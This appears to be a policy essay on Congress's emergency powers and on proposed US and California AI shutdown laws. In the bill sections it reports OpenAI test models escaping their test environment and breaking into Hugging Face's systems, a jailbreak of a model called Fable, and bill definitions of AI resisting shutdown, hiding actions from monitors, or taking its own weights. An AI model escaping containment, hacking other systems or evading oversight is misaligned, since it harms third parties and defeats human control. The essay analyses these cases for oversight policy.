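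Even the four days Congress took to pass the rail law would be slow for some AI emergencies. OpenAI's escaped test models operated unchecked for four days in the summer of 2026. Congress is therefore more likely to approve a shutdown afterwards than to order the first one, as in 1933, when it ratified Franklin Roosevelt's bank closures. The 2024 TikTok law, which took 50 days, is a better guide to how quickly Congress might restrict a technology when it feels strongly but faces no disaster.

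### Federal AI legislation up to December 2026

Congress has passed one notable law on a narrow AI harm, the Take It Down Act of 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. It took eleven months to become law after senators first introduced it, even though only two House members voted against it.

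Rules for the most powerful models have made much less progress. In mid-September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted three Senate proposals, from Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, none with a timetable for a vote. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

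Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by then the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Late that month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

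The elections did not immediately break the deadlock. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) cited a New York Times report that support was growing in both parties but committees were fighting over which should lead. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a new select committee on AI. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper urged the candidates for majority leader to put AI safety on their first day's agenda. Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill, introduced in July, had not passed by December 5, 135 days later. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

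This record doesn't prove that Congress would be slow in a real AI disaster. In 2008 one bad day on the stock market helped change dozens of votes. But the summer's incidents were serious enough to alarm members of both parties, who introduced bills, and none became law. The biggest difference from the four fast laws is that nobody in the White House was asking for a law.

### How Congress lost the legislative veto

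Congress once had an easier way to control the powers it delegated. From 1932 it wrote legislative vetoes into hundreds of statutes. These clauses let one chamber, both chambers or sometimes a single committee cancel an executive decision without the president's signature, so Congress could delegate more power with less risk. President Herbert Hoover had offered the first one in exchange for power to reorganise the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026).

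The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. Under the immigration statute, either chamber of Congress could overrule such a decision. In December 1975, days before its deadline, the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five others. It did so without debate or a recorded vote, and members had not received the text of the resolution.

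Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and present it to the president, but the House had acted alone and had not presented its decision to him. Two weeks later the Court also rejected a legislative veto that required a vote of both chambers.

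Justice Byron White argued in dissent that without the legislative veto, Congress had to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up its lawmaking role to the executive. His warning applies well to emergency powers, because nobody can list every future emergency in a statute.

The Court struck down the veto but left the immigration power in place. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress would not have granted the power without the veto. Courts have since usually treated other statutes the same way, so presidents and agencies have kept powers that Congress gave them on the condition that it could veto their use.

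The National Emergencies Act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. IEEPA used the same procedure, and Legal Planet's *Bring back the legislative veto* (2026) points out that senators could not filibuster such a resolution. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution instead, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, thought it would make little practical difference, because a disagreement between the president and Congress would lead to an impasse either way.

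Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes since the ruling. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013. These vetoes are probably unenforceable, but agencies may respect them because the committees that hold them also influence the agencies' budgets. That influence is useful for routine spending, but a president who has staked his reputation on an emergency has less reason to give way.

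### Votes to end an emergency

The law sets short deadlines for a resolution to end an emergency, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes. A committee has 15 days to report the resolution, and the full chamber should vote within three more. The other chamber then has the same time. If both use all of it, the resolution reaches the president after 36 days. The June 2026 export-control order lasted half that long, though it needed no declared emergency.

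Members of Congress had introduced only 16 such resolutions by February 2025, and one had become law. The same study found no public record of any congressional meeting about ending an emergency between 1980 and 2005.

| Emergency and date of votes | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, February and March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Veto; House override failed, 248–181 |
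| Border wall, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Veto; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| Covid-19, February and March 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | President signed |
| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | None | 51–48 | House did not act |
| Global tariffs, April 2025 | None | 49–49 | Failed in the Senate |
| Brazil, Canada and global tariffs, October 2025 | None | 52–48, 50–46 and 51–47 | House did not act |
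| Canada tariffs, February 2026 | 219–211 | None before the tariff ruling | Supreme Court ended the tariffs |

President Trump declared the border emergency on February 15, 2019, after Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall. Both chambers voted to end it within a month. Trump vetoed the resolution the day after it passed, and the House fell 38 votes short of the two thirds needed to override him. Congress tried again in September with the same result. Under the original procedure, the first two votes would have ended the emergency, which is hard to reconcile with Mathias's view that the change made little difference.

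The one successful resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, three years after Trump had declared it. President Biden already planned to let the emergency end the following month, so the resolution shortened it by about four weeks.

In 2025 Republican leaders in the House also made sure members did not have to vote on Trump's tariff emergencies. The National Emergencies Act sets its deadlines in calendar days, so the House adopted rules that stopped counting the days for tariff resolutions. GovInfo, the government's online archive, lists such rules from April and September. Each chamber controls its own procedure, so a bare majority of the House could disable a safeguard that Congress had written into law. According to ASA's *Update on Tariffs* (2025), the Senate voted three times in October to end tariff emergencies, but the votes had no effect.

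The block expired in February 2026. Three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat Johnson's attempt to renew it, and the next day six Republicans helped pass a resolution ending the Canada emergency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* nevertheless treats the vote as an example of why Congress struggles to restrain presidents. A veto was almost certain, and in January the House had failed to override two others. Both of those bills had originally passed with more than two thirds of the vote, but many Republicans then switched sides. Nine days after the Canada vote, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs.

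Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the tariff case that once a court reads a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, that power may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. According to *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an article in the Texas Law Review, a bare majority can give a president power, but Congress will probably need a supermajority to get it back.

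An article in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, replies that Congress has other tools for resisting a president who threatens a veto. One is its control of spending, which Gorsuch himself mentioned. For example, Congress could forbid the Commerce Department from spending money to enforce a particular order, and put the ban in a budget bill that the president needs.

Political pressure can also end an emergency order without a vote. After Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to suspend wage rules on federal construction work. In October 2005, Representative George Miller introduced the first-ever resolution to end a national emergency, and Bush withdrew the declaration two weeks later. Similar pressure could persuade a president to lift an unpopular AI shutdown. Budget bills are a better check on repeated use of a power than on one order that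 lasts two or three weeks.

### Making emergencies lapse

Some members of Congress from both parties, like the Cato Institute, want emergencies to lapse by default. Republican senators proposed this in 2019, during a Republican presidency (Aftergood, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*, 2019). A House committee approved a later version in September 2024. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reintroduced it on August 20, 2026 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026).

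The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would change the procedure as follows:

1. The president could still declare an emergency and use the powers he named immediately.
2. The emergency and those powers would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving them and the president signed it.
3. Congress could approve some of the powers and leave out others.
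4. If Congress did not approve the emergency, the president could not declare another one over the same circumstances for the rest of his term.
5. Each yearly renewal would need approval too.

This design avoids the problem in *Chadha*. The statute itself would set the end date, so Congress would not have to cancel the emergency, and approval would be an ordinary law that the president would be happy to sign. Either chamber could end an emergency by declining to approve it. The bill sets deadlines for committees and limits debate in the Senate, so a simple majority could approve a justified emergency in time. If a chamber switched off such deadlines, as the House did in 2025, it would make the emergency more likely to lapse instead of protecting it.

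The drawback is that a necessary measure could end because Congress was distracted or deadlocked. Thirty days should usually be enough, since all four of the fast laws took less than half that time. The bill also delays the start of the thirty-day period if an attack or another emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting.

However, it would do little about an AI shutdown, because it exempts emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the law a president would most likely use against a foreign AI company. Project On Government Oversight's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*, a letter supporting an earlier version, notes that several sanctions programmes depend on IEEPA, so supporters have reason not to let long-standing sanctions lapse by accident. IEEPA is also the emergency statute presidents use most. They have declared about three new emergencies under it every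 two years since 1990, according to figures that Gorsuch (2026) quotes in his opinion.

The bill would not cover export-control orders like the one in June 2026 either. Even if it did, that order ended 12 days before a 30-day limit would have expired. Congress would have to put a separate, much shorter time limit into any law on AI shutdowns.

### Two governors who lost their pandemic powers

Some states already had time limits on emergencies when Covid-19 arrived. In Wisconsin, a governor's emergency ends after 60 days unless the legislature extends it. On April 16, 2020, with that limit approaching, the state's top health official, Andrea Palm, used a separate public-health law to extend an order that kept most people at home and many businesses closed. Five days later, the Republican-controlled legislature sued directly in the state supreme court.

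The court ruled 4–3 against Palm in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* on May 13, 22 days after the legislature sued. The majority held that an order governing everyone in the state was a general rule, so Palm should have used the state's emergency rulemaking procedure, which would have let a legislative committee suspend the rule. The majority also held that parts of the order went beyond the health law. The dissenters objected that the procedure was too slow for an epidemic. The ruling took effect immediately, and some bars opened that evening.

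In February 2021 Wisconsin's legislature revoked a Covid-19 emergency, but Governor Tony Evers declared a new one the same day. The state supreme court struck down the new declaration in March, ruling that he could not restart the 60-day limit for the same danger. In 2025 the court, with different members, changed its position on legislative vetoes and struck down a legislative committee's power to block rules, using reasoning similar to that in *Chadha*.

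Under a 1976 Michigan law, a state of emergency ended after 28 days unless both chambers of the legislature extended it. They extended Governor Gretchen Whitmer's Covid-19 emergency until April 30, 2020, but refused to extend it again. Whitmer ended the emergency and immediately declared another, citing both the 1976 law and a 1945 law that had no time limit.

Medical providers sued over Whitmer's restrictions in federal court, and the judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court to interpret the state's laws. On October 2, all seven justices agreed in *In re Certified Questions* that Whitmer could not restart the 1976 law's time limit without the legislature. Four of them also held that the 1945 law was unconstitutional because it gave the governor lawmaking power with too few limits. By then she had used emergency powers without the legislature's approval for 155 days. Three days after the ruling,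 the state's health director reimposed mask rules and limits on gatherings under a third statute.

Both governors' administrations responded to a time limit by looking for a law without one. Federal officials have even more statutes to choose from, so a limit in one may mainly lead them to use another. Courts eventually enforced the limits, but Wisconsin's legislature could bring the case itself, which Congress often cannot do. In 2020, a federal appeals court let the House sue over border wall spending, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2021, after Biden had ended the emergency.

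### Whom the veto points protect

Veto points in Congress slow new laws, which people who fear hasty government often value, but they also make it harder to undo an emergency order that a president has issued under an existing law. Congress can repeal his authority only by passing another law, which he can veto. If all 100 senators vote, he needs the support of 34 to sustain the veto and keep the order in force.

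Those 34 senators can also protect a president who refuses to act. If Congress passed a bill requiring him to shut down a dangerous model, he could veto it and they could sustain his veto. The Trump administration took two models offline in June 2026 and still opposed AI regulation that September, and Congress was in a weak position to overrule it on either decision.

The best time for Congress to limit a shutdown power is therefore before granting it. A president who wants the power has a reason to accept an end date in exchange, much as Hoover offered Congress a veto in 1932. Once he has the power without a limit, he has little reason to sign a bill that adds one.

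## Proposed shutdown laws for AI: who decides, on what evidence, with what review

Two House bills would let a cabinet secretary stop an AI system by emergency order, but neither had become law by early December 2026. Anthropic had circulated a third design, in which a judge would decide, and California was working on its own. All of these proposals aim to replace improvised measures, like the June export-control letter, with a written procedure. They differ on how much the government should have to prove before a model goes offline.

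### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), Lieu and Moran's bill H.R. 9917, would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system or a product containing one, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

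The revenue test may contain a large gap, because a model released in June has earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If a court applied the test to each model separately, the newest models would fall outside the bill until at least the following January. The Department of Homeland Security could argue that revenue from all of a company's qualifying systems should be counted together. It could also close the gap by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

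Within the same 90 days, the department would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
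3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Humans lose control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or "other structured testing".

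Three of the four kinds require no damage. The definition of lost control is so broad that an AI agent might meet it by taking a forbidden shortcut in routine office work, so officials would have wide discretion over when to act.

The homeland security secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The order must be proportionate to the incident and can go as far as a complete shutdown. The secretary acts through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary must also consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom can block the order. The government's main AI testers work at the Commerce Department, so the officials best able to judge the evidence would only advise.

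Lieu and Moran's bill gives the secretary less power than they have described. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release says the secretary could slow or shut down any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the secretary could act against a model that hid its actions from a monitor, even if nobody was hurt. But if testers found that a well-behaved model could help a terrorist design a virus, the secretary could not stop it until someone had used it and at least 10 people had died or the economic damage had reached $100 million.

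A company that receives an order has two ways to challenge it:

- It can petition the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider. The order stays in force, and the secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal.
- It can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it. The text does not require the company to petition the secretary first.

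Some emergency aviation orders must also get their first review within five days, but an independent board decides whether the emergency is real. Under this bill, the official who issued the order would judge the company's objection to it. The appeals court would be independent but would have no deadline, although the company could ask it to suspend the order in the meantime. The order would have no end date. Only the company could use these procedures, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June letter, would need another legal basis to challenge an order.

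A company that defies an order risks a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is almost 15 times its average daily revenue from the system. Other violations cost up to $2 million a day. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might escape any penalty by repairing it afterwards.

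### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company said the test had prompted them to "pursue advanced exploitation", according to a Roll Call report quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the incident involved two of OpenAI's most advanced models and that the company called it "unprecedented". Lieu's office identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol. Roll Call reported that OpenAI had not yet released a model used in the breach.

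OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later and said it addressed the problem. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, and it fits the incident badly.

OpenAI's first defence would be that the incident happened during structured testing. The government has a good answer, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the models had left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the term includes tests that go wrong.

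OpenAI could also argue that the models were not pursuing an unintended goal, since the company had told them to hack. The government would reply that nobody told them to hack Hugging Face. The government's reading is more sensible, but the bill does not define how specific an intended goal has to be.

The government's hardest problem is that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. OpenAI had supplied GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, so an order might cover that model, if it passed the revenue test, but not an unreleased one that had taken part in the same attack. Developers usually use a new model internally before they sell it, so the bill would do least about a new model while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

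The bill would also not have covered the hypothetical case that Colgan and colleagues worry about most, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a frontier model and loses control of it. The firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the system. The original developer might earn enough but would have no control over the adapted copy.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Lieu and Moran also cited the June order against Anthropic. In an opinion article, Lieu disputed the argument that existing powers are enough. He wrote that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

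His criticism of the June order is fair, but his bill would probably not have authorised a better one. Amazon's researchers got round Fable's safeguards, which means the developer failed to anticipate its users. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or adopted a goal of its own, and no one had died. The exclusion for testing might also apply, because the researchers were testing the model.

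Under the bill, Anthropic would have had to be able to suspend accounts that posed a risk, which could have made a narrower response easier. But the bill leaves export controls in place, so the commerce secretary could still send another letter even if officials found that a jailbreak did not count as an incident.

### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the main federal AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. Most of the bill concerns transparency and independent testing, but Section 8 contains a shutdown power better suited to both of the summer's cases.

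Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the emergency power covers any developer of such a model, regardless of revenue.

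The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this makes imminence easier to prove than it sounds, because the risk has to exist now but the disaster could be months away.

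The procedure has two stages:

1. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Each order would have to state what the company must do to have it lifted. Four House members asked Commerce that question, among others, about the June letter. The company could get an expedited hearing within the government, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive every order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

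This bill would more easily cover the Hugging Face break-in because it includes models in development and has no general exemption for testing. The dispute would be about scale, since Commerce would have to show that agents loose on the internet posed a material risk of $1 billion in damage or dozens of casualties. That risk is plausible for agents that could find unknown vulnerabilities, but it would have been hard to prove in the first few hours. The bill's reporting duty does not require this proof. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the duty covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if the model does no harm.

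The Fable jailbreak would be harder to decide. Anthropic mainly argued that other public AI models could find the same software flaws. The FRONTIER Act excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still point out that people already knew about some of the flaws, and could question whether a few minor ones could lead to $1 billion in damage. In June it needed 18 days to get the controls on both models lifted. A provisional order under this bill could last more than twice as long without the secretary making a final finding.

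The bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from choosing whichever statute has the weakest safeguards, but only if they are honest about their reasons. Commerce could describe its next export letter as protection against foreign military intelligence, as it did in June, and argue that section 8 does not apply.

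### Anthropic's draft and the judge's approval

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its harm thresholds are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

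The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. An explicit instruction on only one side would help the developer, even though a sensible judge would consider both.

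Under Anthropic's draft, much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline but requires evaluators to have a government licence. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and accept payment from the company they were examining. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the least demanding audits. Commerce could then go to court with a weak report, and the judge would have no reason to defer to the department's own experts.

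Quartz (2026) reports that the draft is more cautious than the framework Anthropic published in June, which would have given the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models. Hashim thinks the draft reflects the experience of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary orders, but it also has a commercial reason to make all orders difficult.

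*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the court's role by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government. Cimino wanted courts to act on AI models as quickly as they can on urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and said the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". But he accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national-security powers, which seems to conflict with its ban on suspensions by any other agency. A revised draft would need to resolve this conflict, because whether the draft would have prevented the June order depends on it.

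Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He would prefer a formal power that could be quickly challenged in court to the improvised one officials used in June.

Judges can act within hours, as they have against botnets. Commerce's burden of proof in those hours would be the difficulty, because investigators may not have firm evidence about an agent attacking hospitals until the attack is over.

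### The federal designs side by side

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | A present or impending risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Standard of proof | None stated beyond the secretary's own determination | Preliminary determination, then a written finding that the secretary must justify | Commerce must convince the judge, who owes it no deference |
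| Timing of review | After the order; five days for the secretary's answer, no deadline for the court | After the order, in an expedited hearing and then in court | Before the order |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Probably for the judge to set |
| Compensation | None | None in the sponsors' summary | None reported |

The Kill Switch Act lets officials act only after an incident, but it then gives them the most freedom. An order could also last indefinitely, which is hard to justify when the secretary does not have to meet any stated standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act allows earlier action but requires the government to make a stronger case as time passes.

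Under any of these designs, a developer that had done nothing wrong would probably bear its own losses, because the Fifth Amendment seldom requires the government to compensate owners when an order only restricts how they use their property. Compensation would be fairer, especially to customers, who had no part in any mistakes the developer made. It might not make officials much more careful, because the Treasury, not the department that issued the order, would pay.

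### California's plans

The recommendations that Governor Newsom's expert panel released on November 18, under his September executive order, are not yet law. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but a new power to shut down private companies' AI agents would ordinarily need a statute, as would the shorter reporting deadlines. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so whether the recommendations become law will depend largely on his successor and the legislature.

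The panel's 48-hour deadline for reporting most incidents is much better than the Kill Switch Act's 15 days. OpenAI's agents were loose for four days. Under the federal bill, the department might not learn of a similar escape until two weeks after the company discovered it, when an emergency order would probably be pointless.

The panel's preference for several layers of intervention also leaves options between a full shutdown and doing nothing. The Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to consider similar options when writing the rules for companies, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to an earlier version.

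Federal law could override parts of California's plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California could lose its auditors and its 48-hour deadline but keep a shutdown power, because that list does not include shutdowns.

Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Cimino has since said the company would rewrite its wording on state law, and that states should keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no new bill text had followed.

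### Objections to the shutdown bills

The most serious objection to the Kill Switch Act is that officials could misuse it for political ends. The homeland security secretary works for the president, and many AI systems will eventually do something their developers did not intend. An official could overlook such behavior at one company and use it as grounds to shut down another. Lieu answers that a defined process is better than improvisation, and the bill does require a report to Congress and allow court review. But officials could still use the older powers, and the bill's vague definition of lost control would give them another. A narrower definition and an end date would make his answer much stronger.

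Other critics fear that attackers could seize the switch. O'Grady compared it to an encryption chip with built-in government access. The bill would leave the mechanism with the company and let the government only order its use, which makes the comparison weaker. Developers of hosted models can already switch them off, so much of the risk exists today. Lieu and Moran did not address the objection when they announced the bill, and the text does not require companies to secure the mechanism or check that an order is genuine. A forged order could do as much damage as a stolen password. Mobile carriers already have a procedure for confirming requests to cut off phone service, and the department could adopt a similar one in its rules.

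Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that nobody can stop, and he would prefer compulsory monitoring (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). OpenAI's agents did break into another company's computers, though people eventually stopped them. Monitoring is a good priority, but it does not settle what happens when a company sees the warning and refuses to act.

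A shutdown could also hurt hospitals and utilities that depend on the model. Lieu and Moran reply that their graduated system would match the response to the severity of the incident. When writing the general rules, the homeland security secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure and possible backup systems. The bill does not repeat that requirement for an emergency order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident. The company must tell users about the order as far as practicable, but only after receiving it. Anthropic's draft has the opposite problem. Its emphasis is on the harm of a shutdown, with too little attention to the harm of inaction, although a judge or secretary needs to weigh both.

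Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that a reliable shutdown mechanism would help the industry. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, compared it to the brakes that let people drive fast. The argument is persuasive for the technical requirement, because a hospital may trust a system more if someone can stop it. It is less persuasive for a government power without a time limit, which could make that hospital reluctant to depend on an American model.

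### Prospects in the next Congress

The Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it after the November elections, before the current Congress ends. In September the Senate had blocked a simpler bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut down their systems. Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking AI agents and revoking their access, according to Giella.

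Democrats won both chambers in the elections and will control Congress from January. On November 18 House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and has said he would reject any bill that prevents states from going further than federal law. Before the elections, President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.
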